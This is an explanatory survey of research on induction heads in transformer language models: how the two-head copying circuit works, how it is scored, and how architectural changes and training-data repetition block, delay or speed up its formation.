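# Blocking, delaying and speeding up induction head formation in small transformers

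## What induction heads are and how their formation is measured

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated text. When a token reappears in a passage, the head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that token's probability of coming next. For example, if a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after a second "Mrs". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, after finding them in very small models at the AI company Anthropic. A few months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the heads appear abruptly, early in training, at about the time a model starts to use long context to make better predictions. They suggested that induction heads might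 account for most in-context learning, in which a model uses the text in its context to predict better without any change to its weights. Researchers have since tried to block, delay and speed up the formation of the heads to find out how much of in-context learning depends on them.

### Tokens, loss and attention

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really come next get higher probabilities. The loss on the token at position t is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

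L(t) = −ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

The unit is the nat. A token predicted with certainty costs 0 nats, and every halving of the probability adds about 0.69.

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it, and after the last layer a final matrix turns the sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because layers only add to the vector, later layers can read what an early layer wrote unless a component in between cancels it.

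Attention heads move information from one position to another. From the residual stream at each position a head computes three vectors with learned matrices: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at the current position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and a softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

A(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of (q_i · k_j / √d)

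Here d is the length of the key vectors. The head then averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix W_O writes the result into the residual stream at position i:

output(i) = W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) v_j

Saying that a head "attends" to a token just means that A(i, j) is large there. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, while values and the output matrix determine what it retrieves. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can study these two parts separately. Most transformers also contain feed-forward layers, or MLPs, which process each position on its own. Much of the early work on induction heads used "attention-only" models, which have no MLPs.

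### The circuit on the sequence A B C A

Suppose a model has to predict what comes after A B C A. If the text is repeating, B comes next. Two attention heads in successive layers can make this prediction.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous position and writes the identity of the token there into the residual stream.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes |
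|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 4, its query encodes the current token, A. Its keys encode the marks in the right-hand column, not the tokens themselves, so the query matches the key at position 2, where the mark is "preceded by A", and the head attends to that position. The value vector there encodes the position's token, B, and the output matrix raises the logit of B. The previous-token head and the induction head together form the induction circuit.

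An induction head relies on keys that encode the previous token. The head attends to B because A came before it, regardless of what B is, and then copies B. This procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works even on strings of random tokens that no training text contained, where a memorised table of common word pairs would be useless.

In longer texts, A may have occurred several times with different successors. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives hand-written weights for two versions of the task. One version copies the successor of the most recent earlier A, and the other copies the most frequent successor. In the string ACABDACDCA, the last token is A and the earlier As preceded C, B and C, so both versions give C. A trained head need not follow either rule exactly, since a softmax divides its weight among all the matching positions.

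Elhage and colleagues found this scheme in the weights of a two-layer attention-only model, although they later corrected one diagram because a bug had hidden that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested the scheme more directly by replacing the attention patterns in similar models with idealised ones, and described the results in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss that ablating the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing it to match on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The scheme is therefore a nearly complete description of the previous-token head but leaves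 out a fair part of what the induction head does.

In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another way to build the circuit, in which an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one. This needs position information in the residual stream, which their own models did not have.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

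A one-layer model has no earlier head to record, at each position, which token came before. The key at position 2 depends only on the token B and its position, so it is the same vector in A B C A as in D B C A. The head therefore cannot give B more weight in the first text than in the second. Attending to the earlier A doesn't help either, because the value there contains no information about the token that followed it.

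One-layer models learn a cruder kind of copying. Elhage and colleagues describe these models' heads as tables of "skip-trigrams". For example, at the word "in", a head attends back to "keep" and makes "mind" a more likely next token. A head may also copy a token from earlier in the text to places where that token is generally plausible as the next token. Where a head attends is determined separately from what it outputs, so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

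Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, studied the task of outputting, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They proved that if a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of width m and p bits of precision solves this task, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to the text length n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, constant width and precision that grows only with log n.

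Their proof uses a problem in which Alice holds a string of k bits, Bob holds an index, and Bob must name the bit at that index after a single message from Alice. By a standard result, her message needs at least k bits. The proof interleaves the two inputs into one text. Alice's bits are at the even positions, Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and another question mark ends the text. A model that solves the induction task will output the bit Bob wants. In a single attention layer, the result at the last position is a weighted average over all tokens. Alice can summarise her share of that average in a number of bits proportional to hmp, and Bob can add his own share to get the answer. Since her message needs at least k bits, hmp must grow at least in proportion to k.

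The theorem concerns how model size must grow with context length, so it does not by itself rule out induction in a one-layer model of ordinary size. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, a width of 768 and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, hmp is about 147,000, well above the context length. A one-layer model of this size fails instead because its keys lack the preceding token, and training does not produce an elaborate workaround.

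An experiment by Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, isolates the missing piece. They trained one-layer models to look up one of 100 pairs, each a label and a value, from a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. When label and value shared a position, models with vectors of width 16 or 32 got more than 99% right. When the value stood in the position after its label, as successive words do in text, accuracy was about 0.5%, below the 1% or so that naming any value in the list at random would give. Putting the pair into one position is exactly the service that a previous-token head performs for the layer above. (Olsson and colleagues supplied it by another route in their "smeared-key" models, which blend each key with the one before it.)

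### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two things, and a model can show one without the other. The meaning that has drawn more attention comes from the GPT-3 paper (Brown et al., 2020), where a model completes a new example of a task, such as translating English words into French, after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. It is measured by accuracy on such few-shot tasks. The other meaning goes back to work on scaling laws (Kaplan et al., 2020) and refers to a model predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near its beginning. The drop in loss between the early and late tokens measures how much the model gains from context of any kind.

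Olsson and colleagues chose the second, because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks. Their summary number is the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = L(50) − L(500)

Both losses are averages over many texts. A positive number means the model predicts the 500th token better than the 50th. Their paper also gives the subtraction in the opposite order, which only flips the sign. They admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices led them to the same conclusions.

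A more serious problem is that the measure is a difference between two positions, so it doesn't change when a model improves equally at both. After the early jump in training, it was roughly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model was better at every position, but it gained most of its lead within the first ten tokens. Nobody would expect those two models to perform alike on few-shot tasks, so the measure was already a poor guide to few-shot in-context learning in the 2022 data, before later researchers criticised it.

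The same paper's evidence connecting induction heads to few-shot tasks is limited to examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head handled lines such as "April lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon of a new line, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. It also copied random sequences, so it met the strict definition of an induction head. This makes it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but does not show how much they contribute to few-shot performance.

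### Scoring a head

To follow the heads through training one needs a score that works on any model at any stage. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, which they test on random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. The prefix-matching score measures the first. In its simplest form, take m different random tokens and show them twice in a row, so that position m + i repeats position i. The token that an induction head should attend to from there is at position i + 1. The score is the average attention it receives:

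prefix-matching score = (1/m) · Σ_(i=1…m) A(m + i, i + 1)

A score of 1 means that the head puts all its attention on the right token throughout the second copy. Olsson and colleagues repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaged the score over ten such sequences. Random tokens matter since, in natural text, a head could attend to the right word merely because it often follows the current one.

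The prefix-matching score measures only whether a head attends like an induction head, which is half of the definition. A separate copying score, from −1 to 1, measures how much the head raises the probability of the token it attends to. Heads that score high on one usually score high on the other, but in the models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, meaning that they attended to the right token but lowered its probability. A head with a high prefix-matching score therefore still needs to be checked for copying.

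### The phase change of 2022

The later experiments build on a study by Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model over about 10 billion tokens, but only 14 or 15 of each large model, which had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters.

In every standard model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. The paper places this rise at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 nats means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The loss curve also had a bump there, a stretch of unusually steep improvement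 and the only place where the curve was not convex. Olsson and colleagues called the episode a phase change. The standard one-layer models formed no induction heads, and they showed no bump and hardly any rise in the token-loss difference.

The model's predictions changed in the way an induction head should change them. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the last token of "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict because the phrase had occurred before. "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", and the model now predicted that name again.

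Elsewhere, the paper gives an earlier window for the small models, about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The learning rate warm-up ended inside that window, at 1.5 billion tokens, though the authors did not think any scheduled change explained the phase change. Nearly all the models also saw the same text in the same order, but small models trained only on books went through the same transition, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset.

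### What co-occurrence and ablation leave open

Induction heads may form at the same time as the token-loss difference rises because the two have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the phase change may be the point at which a model first learns to make heads in one layer use the output of heads in another. Induction heads would then appear along with any other mechanism that needs two heads in sequence, and the token-loss difference would rise then too, even if induction heads were responsible for only part of the rise.

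Their stronger evidence came from ablation, which means switching off a component and measuring the effect. They ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads across snapshots of the small models. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning, as measured by loss, depended on the induction heads. In models with MLPs, the result was only suggestive, because heads and MLPs interact and the effects of removing them do not simply add up. They ran no ablations on the large models, and they rated their evidence that induction heads supply most in-context learning there as correlational.

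In the main analysis, the researchers recorded every head's attention pattern, then deleted one head's output and ran the model again with the recorded patterns held fixed. If the deleted head is a previous-token head, the induction head still attends to the right place, because its pattern comes from the first run. The procedure therefore measures how a head contributes to the predictions by moving information, but not how it contributes by changing where later heads attend.

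Even a perfect ablation only tests the finished model. That model may rely on induction heads because they formed first and other components adapted to them. If the heads had been unavailable from the start, training might have reached the same predictions another way. A model might also need the heads to learn something else but later be able to do without them, in which case removing them at the end would show little. To test either possibility, a researcher has to change the training itself, by making the circuit easier or harder to form or by removing the data that makes it useful, and then see whether in-context learning appears earlier, later or not at all.

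## The smeared-key experiment and later architectural changes

In the same 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues altered the attention heads of some small models so that a single layer could do the work of the whole induction circuit. The altered models have "smeared keys", which contain the information about the preceding token that the keys of an ordinary one-layer model lack. They then tested whether one-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change and whether two-layer models with smeared keys reached it sooner.

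### How a smeared key works

In a smeared-key model, every head blends the key at each position with the key at the position before it:

new k_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

Each head has its own s, computed as s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α)) from an unrestricted number α that is trained along with the other weights. The formula keeps s between 0 and 1. The head is an ordinary attention head if s is 1, and its key at each position describes only the preceding token if s is 0. The first token of a text has no predecessor, so its key stays as it is. With 12 heads in a layer, the change adds 12 trainable numbers per layer.

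Queries and values stay the same, so a head can find a position by the token before it and still retrieve the token at that position, which is what an induction head has to do.

Take the text X A B C A, where the model should predict B. Suppose that the query at the last A scores 10 against the key of any A and 0 against every other key, and that the head has no preference for particular distances. With s = 0.2, the scores and the resulting attention are:

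| Position | Token | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0 | 0.03% |
| 2 | A | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 | 0.25% |
| 3 | B | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 99.4% |
| 4 | C | 0 | 0.03% |
| 5 | A | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 | 0.25% |

Almost all the attention goes to B, the token to be copied. In general, B outscores the A before it by (1 − 2s) times the strength of the match, so the scheme works only if s is below one half. At s = 0.5, B and both As would score 5, and B would get only a third of the attention.

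The resulting head is cruder than those a two-layer model can form. An ordinary previous-token head writes the preceding token into its own part of the residual stream, whereas a smeared key adds a token's key and the preceding token's key into one vector. In a one-layer model the query also depends only on the current token, so the head can't match both of the last two tokens to an earlier passage, which some heads in two-layer models do.

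### Predictions and results

Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, as measured by loss, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

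They trained one-layer and two-layer smeared-key models, each with an ordinary model of the same size as a control. The ordinary one-layer model showed no phase change, but the smeared-key one did, and its token-loss difference rose. The two-layer smeared-key model went through the phase change earlier than its control. The paper presents these results as curves and doesn't state how much earlier the change came. The main text also mentions "larger models", but the training description lists only the one-layer and two-layer sizes.

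They trained each model only once. The one-layer result is unlikely to be due to chance, since none of their ordinary one-layer models made the transition. The evidence for the shift in the two-layer model comes from a single pair of runs, and several more with different random starts would be needed to tell how much of the shift is due to the keys.

The one-layer result also weakens the common-cause explanation of the phase change, according to which models learn at that point to make their layers work together. A one-layer model has no other layers, so its improvement must come from what a single attention layer can do once the keys include the preceding token. In deeper models, other circuits that span several layers could still contribute.

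The two-layer result is less informative about whether in-context learning has several major sources. Olsson and colleagues describe one earlier transition and no second rise at the usual time, which counts against a large independent source. But any mechanism that builds on induction heads would also have appeared earlier, and a two-layer model has little room for other circuits.

The authors rated the smeared-key evidence "medium" for small models, with or without MLPs, and "weak" for large ones. They rated their ablation evidence "strong" for small attention-only models. For large models, they rated the co-occurrence of induction heads and in-context learning "medium", above the smeared-key evidence. That ranking seems right, because they had observed the co-occurrence in models of up to 13 billion parameters but had tested smeared keys only in models with at most two layers.

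### From the architecture to the mechanism

Later researchers have interpreted the experiment more confidently. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a test of whether the circuit's formation caused the capability to develop, which ablating a finished model cannot show. They also see it as a forerunner of gradient routing, a method that confines the learning of a chosen concept to one part of a network so that developers can later switch that part off.

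The experiment intervenes on induction head formation indirectly, by changing the keys. This change led to both induction heads and better use of context. Concluding that the heads produced the improvement requires assuming that smeared keys don't improve use of context in some other way.

Smeared keys could also lower the loss without induction heads. For example, a head could attend to "good" only where "not" came before it, or distinguish the "York" in "New York" from the English city. However, most uses of neighbouring tokens would help about as much at the 50th token as at the 500th, so they would largely cancel out of the token-loss difference. A rival explanation needs a mechanism that keeps gaining from hundreds of additional tokens, and a mechanism that searches a long context for something relevant is already close to an induction head. Ablating the induction heads of a one-layer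 smeared-key model would directly test whether the improvement depends on them, but the paper's account of the experiment doesn't include this ablation.

A bigger limitation is that smeared keys make induction easier but never prevent it, so the experiment doesn't show what a deeper model would do without induction heads. It does support the claim that a small model gains most of the usual in-context learning, measured by loss, once it can form them. The ordinary one-layer model comes closest to a model with induction heads blocked, but it also lacks everything else a second layer provides.

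Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, which leaves open whether larger models have other mechanisms. In two-layer attention-only models, the only alternative they could think of was simple copying heads, which repeat earlier tokens without matching what came before. They dismissed this alternative because one-layer models also have such heads but don't show the large improvement. They conceded that in large models, which have many more heads, other circuits combining several heads might together contribute more than induction heads do. The mechanism could also change later in training while the token-loss difference stays constant.

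Neither Scherlis nor Tom Lieberum, another outside researcher whose comment appeared with the paper, tested smeared keys. The closest thing to a replication came two years later from a company that wanted to build better language models.

### Shifting the values as well

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, proposed a close relative of the smeared key at the Chinese AI company Baichuan. Each head mixes its current and previous keys with two trainable weights, and its current and previous values with another two:

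new k_j = α₁ k_j + α₂ k_(j−1)

new v_j = β₁ v_j + β₂ v_(j−1)

The weights in each pair add up to one at the start of training but can later take any value, including negative ones. Induction requires the previous token's key and the current token's value, so α₂ and β₁ should dominate.

The researchers tested the design on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before. An ordinary one-layer model had great difficulty with the task. A one-layer model with shifting learned it perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. Giving the ordinary model four layers did not make it learn faster. These findings agree with the smeared-key result and suggest that building the previous-token step is a large part of what makes induction slow to learn.

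Part of the speed, though, comes from how the model is initialized. Xu and colleagues draw α₁ and β₁ at random between 0 and 1, so in a model with many heads, some begin close to the right arrangement. They note that a model with lucky starting values may be able to do some induction before any training. Models usually learn common word pairs before induction, but this order may therefore depend on the architecture.

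The design also needs less width. In an ordinary two-layer model, the vector at B's position has to hold both B and the A before it until the second layer can use them. Xu and colleagues proved that one layer with shifting can reproduce an idealised induction head exactly, while the standard two-layer construction only approximates it and needs vectors twice as wide. These constructions don't prove that a narrower ordinary model must fail, but when the researchers cut the width to 8, the ordinary two-layer model learned the task very poorly.

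Another of their tests bears on whether such changes help with neighbouring tokens in general. They made up about 200 pairs of tokens, gave each pair a random third token, and trained models to predict the third from the first two. Shifting made no difference in models with one, two or four layers, so it is not a general aid to learning short sequences. The test was not demanding, though, since an ordinary attention layer can already learn such sequences, which left little room for improvement.

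In full-size language models, the link to induction becomes less clear. A model with 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, averaged 38.6% on eight benchmarks with shifting and 36.5% without. Xu and colleagues take gains like this as implicit evidence that induction heads matter for language modelling. But they also counted which weights dominated in each of the model's 128 key-value pairs:

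| | Current key dominates | Previous key dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Current value dominates | 50 | 17 |
| Previous value dominates | 9 | 52 |

Only 17 pairs ended up in the induction arrangement, at the top right. The random starting weights would put about 32 there on average, so training moved heads away from it overall. The 17 pairs aren't a count of the model's induction heads, because a deep model can still build those in the ordinary way, from a previous-token head and a head with unshifted keys. Still, the low number suggests that the benefit comes from more than induction.

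The few-shot results support the same conclusion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, shifting raised the score by 3.6 percentage points with five worked examples in the prompt and by 4.0 points with none. If easier induction mainly improved few-shot learning, the gain should have been larger with the examples.

### A separate head for copying

Smeared keys do the job of the previous-token head and leave the model to learn the rest of the induction circuit. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) did roughly the reverse by adding a component at the end of the network that copies tokens from the context. They then counted the induction heads that formed in the layers below.

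The copying head compares a query from the current position with keys from all positions in the context. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, and the probability of copying a token is the total weight on the positions where it occurs. The head therefore assigns probabilities to tokens directly, whereas an ordinary attention head writes a vector that the output layer has to decode.

Two further numbers determine how much the copying head counts. The ordinary output layer assigns a probability c to a special copy token, which never occurs in text and serves only as a switch. The copying head can also put some weight, s, on a "sink" that means there is nothing suitable to copy. (This s has nothing to do with the mixing weight of a smeared key.) The final prediction is:

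p(token) = (1 − λ) p_ordinary(token) + λ p_copy(token), where λ = c (1 − s)

If c is 0.6 and s is 0.1, then λ is 0.54. If the copying head gives B a probability of 0.9 and the ordinary output gives it 0.05, the model predicts B with probability of about 0.51. Training uses only the usual next-token loss, so the model has to learn by itself when to copy.

The copying head can point at B after a second A only if its key at B's position reflects the A before it. That key comes from the network's final hidden state, so the layers below must still provide this information, most simply with a previous-token head. They no longer need a head of their own that uses that information to fetch B.

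Godey and Artzi tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on random sequences shown twice, and counted an attention head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score was above 0.3. On sequences of 128 tokens in total, the copy-paste models had 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. The copy-paste models still copied better. Those that could attend to the whole context in at least some layers predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length. The ordinary model with full attention got worse as the sequences grew, and at 2,048 tokens its loss was 13.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly among all tokens.

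The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies, at least when comparing architectures. An ordinary transformer forms many of them partly because it has no better way to copy. But this doesn't mean a model can do without inductive copying. On these sequences, the added component presumably attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises its probability, which is what defines an induction head. The function has moved to that component, though the layers below it still form a few induction heads. The counts also come from finished models, so they don't show whether the remaining heads formed earlier or later than usual.

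The copy-paste models were better at language modelling overall. With full attention, they reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times as fast. Godey and Artzi's explanation is that the copying head gives the training signal another path into the network. An ordinary output layer compresses the signal from tens of thousands of possible tokens into a much smaller hidden vector, and in their measurements more than 99% of the signal's magnitude was lost. They don't attribute the improvement to easier copying, although about 60% of the tokens in the training corpus have already appeared in the preceding 4,000 or so.

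Two of their experiments support this. When they stopped the training signal from passing through the copying head into the layers below, most of the benefit disappeared, although the head itself could still learn to copy. And when they trained models on single bytes, with a vocabulary of 257, the copying head didn't help. If easier copying were the main cause, the head should have helped there too. The faster training is therefore weak evidence about the value of induction, and so is faster training from any other architectural change that both makes copying easier and alters how the rest of the network learns.

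### Growing and looping the layers

The changes described so far were all meant to help with copying. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studies two changes that developers use mainly to save computation or parameters. A depth-grown model starts with a few layers. At set points in training, the researchers duplicate a block of these layers, and the copies then learn separately. A looped model applies the same block several times with the same weights.

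One experiment measured when in-context learning appeared on a task with images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight labelled images from two classes and then asked for the label of a ninth. Because the labels changed from sequence to sequence, the model had to use the examples to answer. Averaged over eight runs, the grown and looped models learned to do this earlier than an ordinary 12-layer model, though all of them eventually reached close to 100% accuracy. An ordinary four-layer model also learned early. Since the grown model had only four layers for its first 50,000 steps, its advantage may come simply from starting out shallow.

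This few-shot measure on images shows when the ability appeared, but not when the heads formed. To study the heads, Kapl and colleagues used language models with about 3 billion parameters and traced the 12 strongest induction heads, those with the highest final prefix-matching scores, back through training. In the grown model, which ended with 36 layers, ten of the 12 descended from two heads that already had high scores when the model had four layers, before the first duplication. The early duplications disrupted prefix matching only briefly.

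Both the grown and the looped language models also gained more from context than the ordinary one, as measured by the drop in loss from about the 50th token to about the 500th. But they were worse at predicting early tokens, which left them more room to improve. The grown model caught up only around the 1,000th token, and the looped model never did. A model can therefore have a larger token-loss difference while predicting worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that ablating most heads other than induction heads raised their measure of in-context learning. They suggested that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more for the context to contribute.

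Ablation gives better evidence that the grown and looped models depend more on induction heads. When Kapl and colleagues switched off larger fractions of these heads, the token-loss difference and few-shot performance on 19 tasks fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary model. In all three models, though, few-shot performance fell more when they switched off function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate.

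## How repetition in the training data decides whether and when the heads form

Training favors induction heads only if copying from the context improves the model's predictions, which depends on the training data. If tokens rarely recur, or if a recurring token has a new successor every time, looking up the old successor helps little. Since 2022, several groups have varied these properties of the data while keeping the architecture fixed. They first used labelled images, where they could control every repetition, and later ordinary text.

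### Memorising labels or copying them

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer models on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label. The models had to predict the label of a ninth character. Each class of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels, which the researchers call in-weights learning, or find the same character among the eight and copy its label.

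The researchers told these strategies apart with two tests. For few-shot in-context learning, they showed the model two unfamiliar characters four times each, with random labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For in-weights learning, they left the tested character out of the context, so the model could not copy its label.

In "bursty" training sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't just pick the most common label. Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences were better at learning from the context and worse at memorising. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Greater variation within a class, such as drawings by 20 different people instead of one fixed image, also tended to favour learning from the context. This surprised the researchers because variation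 makes the matching character harder to recognise, but the variation hampered memorising even more.

In all these runs every class was equally common, and no model stayed good at both strategies. Chan and colleagues then skewed the frequencies so that the class of rank r appeared with probability proportional to r^(−α). With α = 0 the models learned only from the context, and with a strong skew they memorised the common classes and lost the ability to use the context. At α = 1, where the most common class is ten times as frequent as the tenth, the models memorised common classes and also learned from the context. Word frequencies in natural languages have roughly this skew.

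### Why the heads appear abruptly

Chan and colleagues measured accuracy but did not trace it to particular attention heads. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced their main effects in a model small enough to analyze in detail, with two attention layers of one head each and a classifier on top. Random vectors replaced the images. Accuracy on unfamiliar items rose slowly and then jumped. At the jump, the first layer began to attend to the preceding token and the second to the correct label, forming the induction circuit.

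Reddy explains the effects of the data as a race between memorising the classes and forming an induction head. The model learns both solutions at the same time, and whichever first brings the loss close to zero leaves little error to learn the other from. More classes and more variation slow memorising, while repetition speeds up the formation of the induction head. When class frequencies are skewed, the model memorises the common classes, but the many rare ones still produce enough error to train the head.

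The slow phase before the jump turned out to matter as well. Each sequence contained 8 of the 32 labels, and during this phase the model learned to guess among those 8, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Reddy's simplified formula for the loss shows how this helps. Let N be the number of labels in the context and M the number of labels overall:

y = a · e^p / (e^p + N)

z = g · (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

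z′ = g · e^y / (e^y + 2N)

loss = ln(1 + (N − 1) e^(−z) + (M − N) e^(−z′))

Here p is the strength of previous-token attention in the first layer, a is the strength of matching in the second, and g is how strongly the classifier responds to the labels it receives. The correct label leads the other labels in the context by z and those outside it by z′.

All three strengths start at zero, so y = 0, z stays at zero whatever g is, and only z′ can grow. The slope of the loss with respect to g is −(M − N) / (M(2N + 1)), or about −0.04 for 8 labels out of 32, while the slopes for a and p are exactly zero. The classifier therefore has to learn to favour labels from the context before matching can reduce the loss, and previous-token attention helps only once some matching has developed. Each gain makes the next one larger, which produces the jump.

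If every sequence contains every label once, M equals N and the first slope disappears too. When Reddy trained the small model, whose attention is reduced to three parameters, on such data, only two of six runs found the in-context solution, and the other four settled on a worse one. Ordinary text probably provides a similar intermediate step, since words that have already appeared in a text are more likely than usual to appear again.

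Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, used data closer to text. They generated strings of characters with the pair statistics of Shakespeare, except for a few "trigger" characters. Each trigger was always followed by the same character within a string, and that character was chosen anew for each string. Two-layer models learned the general pair statistics first and an induction head later. The head worked only on the trigger characters if these stayed the same throughout training, but on any repeated character if the triggers changed from string to string. What repeats in the data can therefore affect how general the head becomes, as well as whether it forms.

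### Predicting the onset in language models

The researchers designed these tasks to require copying. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied when the heads form in models that predict the next token of natural text. Their main models had two layers and 50 million parameters, and were trained on one pass through a billion tokens of English web text from the CC-100 corpus.

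They varied the batch size (the number of text chunks the model processes before each weight update) from 4 to 512, with the context size (the length of each chunk) fixed at 1,024 tokens. Separately, they varied the context size from 4 to 2,048 tokens, with the batch size fixed at 16. In each run they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head. They fitted three straight segments to its curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau, and took the first bend as the onset.

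With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. The raw scores looked high only because a head with, say, four tokens to choose from gives each a quarter of its attention by default. At these lengths, more than 95% of the chunks contained no repeated bigram (a pair of adjacent tokens that occurs more than once in the chunk). These runs therefore can't show whether the short context or the scarcity of repetition kept the heads from forming.

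For the remaining models, the onset followed a simple law, where B is the batch size and C the context size:

updates to formation = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Multiplying the number of updates by B · C gives the number of tokens:

| Batch | Context | Updates to formation | Tokens to formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | about 10,200 | 21 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | about 2,800 | 46 million |
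| 1,024 | 2,048 | about 390 | 820 million |

With a shorter context, induction heads take more updates but fewer tokens to form. Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by about 35%, but each update uses twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens rises by about 30%. Doubling the batch size cuts updates by 23% and raises total tokens by 55%. This is probably one reason why published token counts for the phase change differ so much, from tens of millions to the billions that Olsson and colleagues reported.

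The last row of the table shows the set-up of Pythia, a family of public models. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 35 models, including six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Model size had no detectable effect on the onset, which gives some hope that we can learn about large models from small ones.

The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates the law's accuracy. Both counts contain the factor B · C, which varies greatly across the models and would produce a high correlation by itself. In a stricter test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

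Repeat runs with three random seeds also show that the law is less accurate for longer contexts. At batch size 16 with a context of 1,024 tokens, the onset came after about 3,200 updates, close to the predicted 2,800. With a context of 2,048, it came after about 2,900, well above the predicted 1,800. The benefit of longer contexts therefore seems to level off. The law's constant probably also depends on factors the law omits, such as the learning rate and the vocabulary.

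### Later onset and slower rise

Aoyama and colleagues distinguish two effects a setting can have on the heads. "Shifting" makes the prefix-matching score start to rise earlier or later, and "slanting" changes how steeply it rises after that. Smaller batches shifted the onset to later updates but had no clear effect on the slope. Shorter contexts delayed the onset and flattened the rise.

A longer context adds tokens to each update and also contains more repeated bigrams. To separate these effects, the researchers kept the batch and context sizes fixed and selected chunks of natural text so that a chosen share contained a repeated bigram. This requires short contexts, since almost every 1,024-token chunk contains one, and they found that 64 tokens worked. When 30% of the chunks contained a repeated bigram, the lowest share tested, no induction heads formed. Above that share, more repetition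 made the score rise more steeply and end higher, but had no significant effect on the onset.

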